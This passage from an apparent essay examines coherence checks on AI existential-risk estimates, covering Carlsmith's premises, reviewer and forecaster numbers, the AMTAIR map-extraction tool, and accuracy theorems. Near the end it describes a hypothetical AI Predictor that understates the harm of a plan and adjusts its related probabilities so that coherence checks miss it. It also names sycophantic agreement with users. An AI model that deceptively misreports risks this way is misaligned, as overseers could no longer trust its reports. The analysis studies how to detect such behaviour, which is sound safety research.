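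*Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the argument, reports that a year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reaching 10% by changing only one of his original credences would require multiplying it by about 1.95. Timelines, Incentives, High-impact failures and Catastrophe are already too high to increase that much. Even certainty about Timelines would raise the total only to 7.9%. Alignment difficulty or Disempowerment could account for the change alone if either rose from 40% to about 78%.

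Carlsmith could also have reached the new total without changing the probability of any premise, because a power-seeking catastrophe might happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. In the discussion of the draft, Carlsmith said he thought such cases made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be 10.3%. A checker that had only the old premise probabilities and the new total could not determine whether he had revised the probability of a premise or of the routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

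### What the reviewers' totals show

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own credences in the six premises and for an overall probability of doom by 2070, which they did not have to calculate from the premises. Nine reviewers gave numbers for all six.

| Reviewer | Product of the six credences | Stated overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.41% | 0.4% |
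| Daniel Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 30.0% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 0.000022% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |

The overall probabilities range from two in ten million to 65%, but eight of the nine are close to the product of their component probabilities. Thorstad almost certainly got two in ten million by multiplying, since few people could reach that figure by intuition and find that it matched six separate judgements. Most of the others probably multiplied too, so the agreement shows little more than correct arithmetic.

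Kokotajlo's 65% is well above his product of 43.5%. The two figures are consistent if the product is only a lower bound, but software could work out what the gap implies. The remaining 21.5 percentage points must come from catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. Carlsmith thinks the last three premises would be true in almost any power-seeking catastrophe, and such a catastrophe also requires that someone has built APS systems. That leaves cases in which Incentives or Alignment difficulty is false.

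Kokotajlo put Timelines at 77%, Incentives at 90% and Alignment difficulty at 75%. The probability that APS systems are feasible but at least one of the other two premises is false is therefore 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 25%. For these cases to supply 21.5 points, catastrophe would have to happen in about 86% of them. His credences in the last three premises imply that the chance of catastrophe is about 84% when Incentives and Alignment difficulty are both true. On these assumptions, he would have to believe that catastrophe is at least as likely when one or both are false.

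That belief violates no axiom, but it is odd, and there are better explanations. Kokotajlo worried that breaking an argument into many stages biases the answer, so he may have trusted his overall judgement more than his credences in the premises. His 65% may also include other kinds of AI catastrophe. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for Carlsmith's conclusion and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. A direct estimate above the product is therefore a reason to ask the author what else it includes.

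### Extracting a map from text

Most authors do not lay out their premises in a table as Carlsmith did. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract an argument map from an ordinary document and attach probabilities to its claims. AMTAIR builds on MTAIR, an earlier project in which people made such models by hand.

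Meyer explains in the chapter *AMTAIR* that the system works in two stages. First, a language model lists the claims and the influences between them in an indented text format called ArgDown. Software then generates a question for every probability the map might need, and a language model answers these questions in an extended format called BayesDown. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim has a table of credences conditional on the claims that influence it.

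A Bayesian network needs only the conditional credences for a claim with arrows into it. AMTAIR also includes questions about the claim's overall probability and the probability that it is false, and the extra answers make a coherence check possible. For "the grass is wet", which depends on rain and a sprinkler, it generates ten questions, although four numbers would be enough.

Meyer's sample entry for existential risk contains such a surplus number. It puts existential risk at 0.10 overall, 0.65 if AI systems seek power and 0.001 if they do not. If p is the probability that they seek power, total probability requires

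0.65p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.10

which gives p ≈ 0.15. The entry is coherent only if power-seeking has about that probability elsewhere on the map. If power-seeking were at 0.30, the two conditional credences would imply an existential risk of about 0.20, twice the stated figure.

In the map that AMTAIR extracted from Carlsmith's argument, two connected entries fail this test. One gives existential catastrophe a probability of 0.05 overall, 0.95 if AI permanently disempowers humanity, and 0 if it does not. The other gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208. Together they imply a probability of catastrophe of 0.95 × 0.208 ≈ 0.198, about four times the stated 0.05.

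The check probably failed because the extraction attached the number for one stage of Carlsmith's argument to another. The product of his first three credences is 0.208, which is the probability that Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty are all true. Disempowerment comes two premises later. The product of the first five credences is 0.054, and 0.95 × 0.054 gives the expected 0.051. Carlsmith's credences are coherent, so the error was in copying them. The display code that Meyer prints would label the two boxes 0.21 and 0.05, and a reader could easily take both for Carlsmith's estimates.

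Meyer's demonstration with rain and a sprinkler also contains errors that a check would catch. Rain has probability 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not, so the sprinkler's total probability should be 0.322. The table gives 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for wet grass, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. Swapping them back leaves a smaller error, because the conditional credences imply 0.453 for wet grass. The difference, 0.0048 before rounding, equals the joint probability of wet grass, no rain and no sprinkler. Someone probably calculated the total when the probability of wet grass given neither rain nor sprinkler was set to zero, then changed that probability to 0.01 without updating the total.

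Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists Carlsmith's premises with credences of 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, which Meyer attributes to the MTAIR model. Carlsmith published different credences. The product of the listed credences is 6.4%, but the chapter gives the total as 5%. A total can conflict with its premises in this way if someone copies it from elsewhere, but not if it is calculated from them.

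### What AMTAIR does and what it leaves for later

Meyer built a system that turns a document into a diagram. It writes the questions, puts the answers in a table and draws an interactive network. He reports that it turned Carlsmith's argument into a map of 23 claims and 29 links within minutes, and that the full map required more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith's premises come with only six probabilities. The language model used his explicit estimates where it could and inferred the rest, so a conflict on this map may be between two of the model's guesses.

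The system doesn't yet check for conflicts like those described above. Meyer writes that the format would allow a "future system to detect and resolve inconsistencies". His example of a coherence rule is that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, but the faulty entries all satisfy it. In the excerpt from Carlsmith's map, catastrophe has 0.05 and its negation 0.95. Asking for both probabilities adds little here, because the model receives all the questions in one prompt.

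Large-scale validation also has not been done yet. Meyer describes what a test with five to ten experts should measure, and much of his results section discusses what such a test "would likely reveal". In the thesis's *Conclusion*, he calls the validation so far preliminary. Live links to prediction markets have been designed but not built. They could supply direct estimates from people who had never seen the map.

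In a small comparison Meyer ran, two people independently extracted maps by hand from a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The two people agreed almost completely on the main claims and links, but some of their conditional probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. Meyer notes that reasonable readers could assign anything from 0.4 to 0.7 to the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare".

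When a paper states some of its probabilities in words, a coherence check partly tests the numbers the reader assigns to those words. Suppose a paper says that AI may intensify cyber warfare, that this would probably lead to a wider war, and that the overall risk of such a war through AI is about 30%. A reader who takes "may" as 0.4 and "probably" as 0.7 gets 0.28 for this route, which is compatible with the 30%. A reader who chooses 0.7 for both gets 0.49, which conflicts with the 30% because one route can't be more probable than the overall risk.

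### How filling gaps removes conflicts

Real arguments rarely contain every number that a Bayesian network needs, so AMTAIR fills the gaps using the principle of maximum entropy. From all the probability distributions that fit the stated numbers, it chooses the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the possible worlds. For worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If nothing is known about a claim, this method gives it a probability of 0.5.

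Suppose the sample entry on existential risk had no credence for power-seeking. Only one value, about 0.15, fits the other three numbers, so a program that follows the principle must fill it in, and the completed map then passes any check. But if asked, the author might have said 0.30, which would have exposed a conflict with the stated 0.10 that the filled-in value hides.

A cruder program might ignore the surrounding numbers and fill the gap with 0.5. The probability of existential risk would then be about 0.33 instead of 0.10, and the check would report a conflict between the author's numbers and one the author never gave.

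Maximum entropy also adds assumptions of independence. If a map assigns 0.9 to one claim and 0.8 to another and states no connection between them, the maximum-entropy distribution treats them as independent and puts the probability that both are true at 0.72. The rules of probability allow anything from 0.7 to 0.8, so an author who later directly estimates the conjunction at 0.78 is coherent, but a program that compares this estimate with the filled-in 0.72 will report an error.

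A checker can avoid these problems by testing only the stated numbers and leaving the rest unknown, as a linear program does. Filling the gaps afterwards is still useful for drawing the diagram or calculating a single estimate, as long as the software marks which numbers it supplied.

### A tree with room for a second estimate

Published estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction range from below 0.01% (computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 99.99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Both estimates can be coherent, because the rules of probability apply to each person's credences separately. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an online tree to help people find the sources of such disagreements.

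The user chooses a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree divides the future into mutually exclusive cases. It first splits them by whether AI makes the danger worse. If AI does, the next split is whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or from several. Cases with one dominant system are split by whether that system has an internal model of the danger it is causing. A missile detection system that a nuclear power trusts with retaliation, for example, would be dangerous without such a model. If the system does have a model, the tree splits the cases again by whether it expects the danger to occur.

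The user sets the probability of each branch and of catastrophe at the ends of the branches. The tool then uses the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe at each point higher up. For example, suppose a user thinks that in an AI-driven world there is a 40% chance that one system dominates, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does and 10% if the danger is spread across several systems. The probability of catastrophe in an AI-driven world is then 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18. Like Carlsmith's 5%, this figure can't conflict with the numbers below it because it is calculated from them.

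The tool also lets a user override the calculation by setting a probability higher up the tree. The user can still edit the numbers further down, but they no longer affect the result at the top. A button switches the display between the user's number and the one the tool calculates from the numbers below it. The tool therefore holds both a direct estimate and a decomposed estimate of the same event, and a coherence check would only have to compare them.

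If the user in the example overrides the 18% with 10%, at least one number has to change. The chance of catastrophe is 30% in one kind of world and 10% in the other, so the overall chance could be 10% only if the more dangerous kind had zero probability, but the user put it at 40%.

A user may also override a value to skip the branches below it. Resetting the tree puts every value at 50%, so if a user then sets only the top value, the rest are defaults rather than credences. A check would need a record of which values the user chose. The tree's preset worldviews need similar care, because a language model estimated them from prominent people's public statements, and those people have not endorsed them.

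Users can enter ranges instead of single numbers. Wide ranges can remove a conflict, which makes a set of credences easier to defend but also harder to test. Suppose a user keeps the 40% but puts the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 50% with one dominant system and between 5% and 20% with several. The total can then be anything from 7% to 32%, so the override of 10% fits. It fits even if the user was quite sure of the 30% and the 10% and widened the ranges only to be safe.

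The tool can also label a tree as an inside view, based only on the user's own model of events, or as an outside view, which includes considerations beyond that model. An inside-view tree and an outside-view tree may give different totals without incoherence, since the inside view is what the user would believe if their model were right.

*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* combines the two kinds of view in a model based on Carlsmith's argument, which gives weight to outside estimates alongside its own result. People who discussed the model recommended equal weights. If the outside estimate were 1%, averaging it with Carlsmith's 5.1% would give about 3%. Someone who adopts 3% as their credence in the conclusion but keeps Carlsmith's credences in the premises is incoherent, because the premises imply a probability of at least 5.1%. Averaging changes only the credence in the conclusion,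 so they would have to restore coherence separately, either by lowering Disempowerment from 40% to about 24% or by spreading the reduction over several premises.

### Numbers that forecasters gave separately

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, how likely Carlsmith's premises were. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023: 80% for Timelines, 90% for Incentives, 58% for Alignment difficulty, 25% for High-impact failures, 5% for Disempowerment and 40% for Catastrophe. The product of these medians is about 0.2%, but the median forecast for all six premises being true was 1%, about five times as high.

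If one person had given these numbers, they would violate the chain rule. The question was about all six premises being true, so the answer should equal the product, and other routes to catastrophe can't explain a higher answer. But these numbers are group medians, which can violate the chain rule even if every member's probabilities are coherent. An example with three imaginary forecasters and two premises shows this.

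| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Cho | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

All three forecasters multiplied correctly, but the medians for the premises multiply to 0.04, while the median for both being true is 0.18. So the fivefold gap among the superforecasters doesn't show that any of them was incoherent. A check would have to use each forecaster's own answers, many of which are in a public spreadsheet.

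Even those answers need preparation. One forecaster gave two sets of probabilities, for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Another appeared in the data with answers of 0.01% to various questions, but Carlsmith judged from the written review that the right entries were "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%". A program that accepted 0.01% each time would have tested credences the forecaster did not hold. Averaging can also cause a mismatch. If a person's two credences are both 0.8 on one definition and both 0.2 on another, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, but averaging the credences first makes each 0.5 and gives a product of 0.25.

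After forecasters gave probabilities for the premises, the survey asked whether the product differed significantly from the probability they would have given the conclusion directly, and in which direction. A forecaster who answered yes was reporting a conflict in their own credences. But the question came after the premises and invited forecasters to multiply first, so their direct estimate was not fully independent of the product. A better design would ask some forecasters for the probability of the conclusion weeks before showing them the premises.

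The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how their estimate of AI extinction risk would change if certain events happened. Meyer reproduces one set of results in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. The experts' baseline probability of extinction was 17%. They gave a 37% chance of what the study calls administrative disempowerment by 2030, and put the probability of extinction at 31.6% if it happens and 14.3% if it does not. By the law of total probability, these estimates imply an extinction probability of 0.37 × 0.316 + 0.63 × 0.143, or about 20.7%. With the same conditional probabilities, a baseline of 17% would require the event to have a probability of about 16%.

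The results include two more events, a warning involving power-seeking AI by 2050 and the absence of aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. The same calculation gives totals of 17.5% and 18.9% for these, which are closer to 17%. The figures also come from group medians, so the 20.7% doesn't prove that any expert was incoherent, although a single expert who gave these four numbers would have broken the law of total probability. Using means instead of medians wouldn't solve the problem, because the mean of a product is generally not the product of the means.

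Medians preserve the entailment rule. If everyone in a group gives a catastrophe by 2050 at least as high a probability as one by 2030, the group's median for 2050 can't be lower than its median for 2030. If the same people answered both questions, a lower median for 2050 would prove that at least one of them was incoherent. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. Both sets rise with the deadline, as coherence requires, but they could also rise if a few people in each group were incoherent, so the medians don't rule out individual violations.

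Differences in wording can also look like violations. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by the same year. Carlsmith notes that the two estimates are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, though he leaves open whether the difference justifies so large a gap. If every AGI counts as an APS system, the entailment rule requires AGI to be no more probable than APS systems, and the estimates satisfy it. They would break the rule only if every APS system counted as AGI.

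The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% chance of AGI gives a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, compared with their 1% for Carlsmith's six premises. The 1% is for 2070, 130 years earlier, so the higher figure for 2200 does not contradict it.

A difference in values can lower an estimate even when people agree about what will happen. Carlsmith regards his Catastrophe premise, that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would count as an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics. The superforecasters' median for this premise was 40%, and Carlsmith's credence was 95%. Replacing their median with his credence would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing what they expect to happen.

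## The view that a failed check exposes a faulty estimate

Nobody can yet grade an estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity by 2100. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr argued in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) that people can still find mistakes in such estimates. If two estimates cannot both be right, at least one is wrong, and a person can establish this without knowing the right answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time. A record can only stand or improve, so some of those forecasts had to be wrong.

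The argument is harder to make for probabilities than for flat predictions. If someone puts 0.6 on a claim and 0.6 on its negation, no outcome proves either number false, because an event with a probability of 0.6 may or may not happen. One way to explain the error is to suppose that the available evidence supports some correct probability for the claim. Potash (2026) uses this idea in *Latent Coherence* to calculate the minimum error implied by a conflict. Suppose someone's direct estimate of an event is 0.10 and their decomposed estimate is 0.16. Whatever the correct probability is, the two errors add up to at least 0.06, so at least one estimate is off by 0.03 or more. Potash does the calculation in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%.

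The minimum is zero when both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a large error.

### A test that leaves nothing out

The full test that Andrews recommends detects every conflict among the elicited numbers, whereas a benchmark of selected rules, such as the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues, can miss some. The arbitrage profit can therefore serve as a score that needs no outcomes or human raters. It can also be a training penalty, because it is zero only for coherent credences and changes smoothly as the model's answers change. Developers would not have to decide in advance which probabilities the model should hold. A model can answer thousands of questions about combinations of the same few events, while a human subject would tire of hundreds. Andrews suggests that a second model could look for questions that the first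 is likely to get wrong. He would also include several wordings of each question and count any disagreement between them as a violation.

That last rule may seem unsuitable for a language model. Dragonevskiy imagines a model trained on text by two authors, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. If each has a recognisable style, a model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first author's style and 0.3 in the second's. Both are reasonable predictions, because style is evidence of who is writing. But at those odds a bettor could pay 30 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, sell the same bet for 70 cents, and keep 40 cents either way.

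Dragonevskiy replies that the person asking chooses the style freely, so the style is not evidence about the claim. The model predicts text well but is still a bad source of probabilities. Training it on more text of the same kind would not help, because ordinary training never compares the model's answers to the same question asked in two styles.

Philosophers have a more general objection to tests based on Dutch books: nobody is really betting. The bets in a coherence check are only a way to show that no probability distribution fits the numbers, but the objector can then ask why anyone should want one to fit, and the best answer doesn't involve money.

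### Why incoherence costs accuracy

For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better total Brier score in every possible world. De Finetti proved an early version of this. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce built on it to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability, and in 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues extended it to a wide class of other accuracy measures.

The table shows the scores for someone who puts 0.6 on a claim, X, and 0.6 on its negation. Each score is the squared error on X plus the squared error on "not X", and lower is better.

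| Credences in X and in not X | Total if X is true | Total if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The incoherent credences of 0.6 and 0.6 receive a penalty of 0.52 whichever way things turn out, while 0.5 and 0.5 receive 0.50. The person could have known before the outcome that a better pair was available. In this sense a failed check exposes a fault, even though no outcome could prove either 0.6 false.

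A diagram shows why this always works. It plots the credence in X on one axis and the credence in "not X" on the other. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the person's point to the actual world's point. The shortest path from (0.6, 0.6) to the line meets it at a right angle at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either world is the squared length of that path (0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02) plus the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that world (0.50).

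With other logical relations, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and then the gain is larger. Suppose someone gives doom by 2050 a probability of 0.3 and doom by 2100 only 0.1, which breaks the entailment rule. The nearest coherent credences are 0.2 and 0.2. Moving to them lowers the total by 0.02 if doom comes by 2050 or does not come by 2100. If doom comes between those dates, the total falls by 0.22, from 0.90 to 0.68. Dragonevskiy proves that, in general, moving to the nearest coherent set lowers the total by at least the squared distance moved.

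The guaranteed gain in accuracy is small when the conflict is small. Someone with estimates of 0.10 and 0.16 for the same event could replace both with 0.13, which would be certain to reduce their total squared error by 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018. Incoherent credences may be inaccurate by far more than this, but the theorem does not prove that they are, and the only way to find out is to compare them with outcomes.

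The theorem also applies only to the total error, not to the error on each claim. If X is true, changing the probabilities of X and "not X" from 0.6 each to 0.5 each raises the error on X from 0.16 to 0.25, and the total improves only because the error on "not X" falls. Most readers of an argument map care more about its conclusion than about the total error across its claims, and the theorem does not guarantee a better estimate of the conclusion.

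The most natural repair isn't guaranteed to improve accuracy either. A person who trusts her 0.6 for X might lower "not X" to 0.4. As the table shows, this helps a lot if X is true and hurts a lot if X is false. The only coherent pairs that beat the original in both cases have a credence in X between about 0.49 and 0.51. She may still be right to choose 0.6 and 0.4 if she has good reasons for the 0.6, but then she is relying on those reasons and not on the theorem.

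The theorem also does not show that a coherent person is more accurate than an incoherent one. If X is true, someone with credences of 0.9 in X and 0.2 in "not X" has a total squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.50 for a coherent person who gives 0.5 to each. The incoherent person could have done better still, but a reader who chose the person who passed the check would have chosen the less accurate of the two.

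### Reasoners who cannot be fully coherent

It may seem harsh to call every failed check a fault if nobody can be fully coherent. This objection has some force, because testing a large set of claims for coherence is NP-complete, and neither people nor computers can be expected to keep thousands of connected credences consistent. A standard that everyone fails also wouldn't help distinguish good estimates from bad ones.

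The usual reply is that incoherence comes in degrees. In the early 2000s, Mark Schervish and colleagues measured it by the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book, scaled for the size of the bets. The philosopher Julia Staffel has since worked out what such measures mean for reasoners with limited abilities. People who cannot reach full coherence can still get closer to it, and the accuracy argument gives them a reason to try. Moving halfway from 0.6 and 0.6 towards 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.55, which reduces the total squared error to 0.505 whether the claim is true or false, three-quarters of the reduction that full coherence would bring.

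Partial repairs also work when a map is too large to check as a whole. For example, a program can test every group of up to three claims in a manageable time, because the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Dragonevskiy shows that moving credences to the nearest set that satisfies only some of the constraints, such as those for negation and entailment, still improves the total Brier score in every possible world, even if other conflicts remain.

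Comparisons between people depend on the measure, however. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to the same five unrelated claims and their negations. The first gives 0.6 to both one claim and its negation, and is coherent about the other four. The second gives 0.55 to all five claims and their negations. The first is twice as incoherent by arbitrage profit (0.10 against 0.05), because that measure depends on the worst conflict. The second is slightly more incoherent by squared distance (0.025 against 0.02), because the small conflicts add up. Anyone who says that one forecaster is more coherent than another therefore needs to name the measure, unless all reasonable measures agree.

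### Training models to be consistent

If incoherence is a fault that comes in degrees, developers can train models to reduce it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to be consistent in every way, including in their probabilities. They point out that language models usually learn from one answer at a time, while many of their failures are visible only when someone compares answers. For example, a model may agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. Each reply can look sensible alone, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the replies to users who ask the same question but hold opposite opinions.

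They propose a function that scores a group of answers together, for instance 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training can treat consistency as a strict requirement, or add the score to the ordinary training objective with a weight that sets how much it counts. Another method finds the nearest consistent version of the model's answers and trains the model towards it. Andrews regards his penalties as instances of this programme. He thinks theorems like de Finetti's add to it by identifying which consistency conditions to impose.

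One objection is that someone still has to specify what counts as consistent, which could be as hard as specifying the right answers. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers conflict is much easier than producing good ones, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is plausible for a claim and its negation, but less obvious for an argument map, where people may disagree about how two boxes are related.

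A model can also become consistent in useless ways. If it gives 0.5 to every claim and every negation, it passes every negation check but conveys nothing. Pres and colleagues therefore want training for consistency to run alongside ordinary training, or to follow it with limits on how far the model may drift. They do not argue that models should be perfectly consistent, and they leave open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it makes the model too rigid.

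Scientist AI, a design from the non-profit LawZero, deals with useless consistency through its training target. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called the Predictor that only estimates how probable statements are. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of hypotheses about the world and updating them on a fixed body of data. The training objective must be zero if the Predictor's answers match the posterior and positive otherwise. Because the posterior is a single probability distribution, the objective penalises any incoherent set of answers. It also penalises coherent answers that the data do not support, including 0.5 for everything.

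The Predictor can answer a question directly or through intermediate statements that another component, the Explainer, proposes. In the second case, it estimates the probability of each statement and of the answer if that statement were true, then averages. Potash notes that the two methods agree only if the probabilities obey the law of total probability, and he found in tests that current models without this training vary widely in how closely they follow it.

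Bengio and colleagues hope this will make a false estimate hard to defend. Suppose the Predictor says that a plan has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Asked for an explanation, it gives a 50% chance that the plan lets an AI agent move a bank's money, a 30% chance of harm if so, and a 1% chance otherwise. These figures imply a 15.5% chance of harm, which conflicts with the 2% answer, and the training objective penalises the conflict. To keep the 2%, the Predictor could lower the 30% to 3%, but then it would also have to give misleadingly low answers to other questions about agents with access to money.

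A Predictor that lowered all the related probabilities together could be perfectly coherent, and then no coherence check would catch it. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that training is unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because only a tiny fraction of possible Predictors would underestimate harm in this coordinated way and because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both reasons depend on assumptions about training that they have not yet tested on a working system. They also accept that a real Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution, and that the posterior itself can be wrong if there is too little data.

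## The view that checks reward the appearance of consistency

A person or model can pass every coherence check while understating all the related risks together. Sceptics think this happens easily and often. Passing requires no knowledge of the subject, so readers who reward a pass will get estimates that look consistent but are no better than before. Several researchers who design these checks accept much of this argument.

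### Forecasters who know nothing

A forecaster can answer 50% to every question without thinking about any of them. Paleka and colleagues point out that this forecaster passes their checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It passes seven of their ten checks in all. If X, Y, "X and Y" and "X or Y" all have probability 0.5, both sides of AndOr equal 1, the bounds in And and Or hold, and no claim is more probable than one it entails. The forecaster fails only But, Cond and CondCond. Cond, for instance, requires "X and Y" to have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5.

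A forecaster can pass all ten checks by treating every basic question as a separate fair coin flip, although Paleka and colleagues expect a variety of checks to be hard to satisfy without a consistent model of the world. The forecaster gives 0.5 to X and to Y given X, 0.25 to "X and Y", 0.75 to "X or Y", and 0.125 to three claims together. It has to understand words like "both" and "either", but it needs no knowledge of elections or missiles.

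Asking about a set of alternatives would catch a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything. If exactly one of three candidates must win, 0.5 for each adds up to 1.5. To pass, the forecaster would have to know how many candidates are running, so more varied questions do require some knowledge of the election, though not much. An AI risk estimator can easily use this safeguard, since it takes only the time to answer more questions.

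A dogmatist can pass the checks however varied they are. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one such forecaster, who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Similarly, someone who is certain that AI progress will stop for good next year can give every claim a credence of 0 or 1. For such credences the rules of probability reduce to ordinary logic, so any story that doesn't contradict itself will pass.

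Conditional credences are even easier to get past the check. Let A again be "AI systems become extremely powerful" and D "AI systems destroy humanity". If someone sets P(A) to 0, the linear program multiplies every credence conditional on A by zero, so it accepts any values for them, even 0.9 for D given A together with 0.9 for "not D" given A.

Andrews and Sarkar also note that a model which had memorised the outcomes would have zero incoherence. It would get the same score as a dogmatist whose beliefs were consistent but false.

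*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), by the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, describes a coherent belief that did great harm. Someone who gives 99% to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does is coherent. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and did not start a timely treatment programme, which researchers estimate led to some 330,000 deaths. A person who gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to its not being the cause is incoherent, because the two add up to 100.9%, but would have started treatment. The coherent person's total squared error on the two claims is 1.96, and the incoherent person's is about 0.0001. Both people would pass under the thresholds of Paleka and colleagues.

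### Four repairs of one conflict

When a check finds a conflict, it does not determine which number to change. In the missile example, the three premise credences imply a probability of at least 0.16 for a mistaken launch, C, but the direct estimate is 0.10. Changing any one of the four numbers can remove the conflict. The table shows each repair and the probability the person should then give C if they learn that A is true, or that both A and B are.

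| Repair | P(C) | P(C) after learning A | P(C) after learning A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise C to 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Lower A to 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Lower B given A to 0.3125 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Lower C given A and B to 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

All four pass, but they make different claims about the world. In the first, a mistaken launch is more likely than the person thought. In the second, the country has an even chance of keeping a human in charge of its missiles. In the third, the radar is more reliable, and in the fourth, the AI system more often refrains from launching after a false alarm.

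The last three repairs all give C a probability of 0.10, so a reader who looks only at the conclusion can't tell them apart. But if the country announces that its AI system may now fire without approval, the person who lowered A has to double their estimate of C to 0.20, while the other two raise theirs only to 0.125.

Each repair also makes C exactly as probable as "A and B and C", which leaves no probability for a launch that happens any other way, such as through an officer misreading the radar. Someone who takes that possibility seriously would have to change the numbers further.

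Evidence could help to choose between the repairs. Records of false alarms are relevant to B, and tests of the launch system are relevant to C given A and B. A coherence check uses none of this evidence, so an estimator who studies the radar records and one who changes whichever number is least embarrassing to change can both pass.

### Working back from the answer

An estimator with a favoured conclusion can avoid the conflict by adjusting the probabilities of the premises. Carlsmith's six credences multiply to 5.1%. By moving each one by up to ten percentage points, he could have reached any result from 1.6% to 12.7%. Few readers could say with confidence that a premise deserves 40% rather than 45%, so no single change would look suspicious. In a longer argument, each premise needs a smaller change.

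It is even quicker to leave one number until last and calculate it from the others, as most of Carlsmith's reviewers probably did. This is an honest use of the chain rule, but it guarantees that the numbers pass the check.

Recording credences before the estimator sees any conflict helps with both problems. The estimator writes down a direct estimate of the conclusion, waits some weeks, gives credences in the premises without multiplying them, and publishes both with their dates. If they conflict, the estimator also publishes the repair and the reason for it. Readers can then see whether the estimator adjusted the premises to fit the conclusion or the reverse. With a language model, using separate sessions has much the same effect as waiting.

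This is probably the most useful safeguard for people who estimate AI risk, because it takes almost no effort and most of them work alone. But someone who has told interviewers "10%" for years will remember the figure while filling in the premises, and can multiply roughly in their head, so they could still fit the premises to it. A research team could avoid this by asking one group for the premises and another for the conclusion, but a mismatch might then reflect disagreement between people rather than incoherence in any one person's estimates. Readers also can't tell from a record of a changed number whether the change was right.

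### Learning the form of the test

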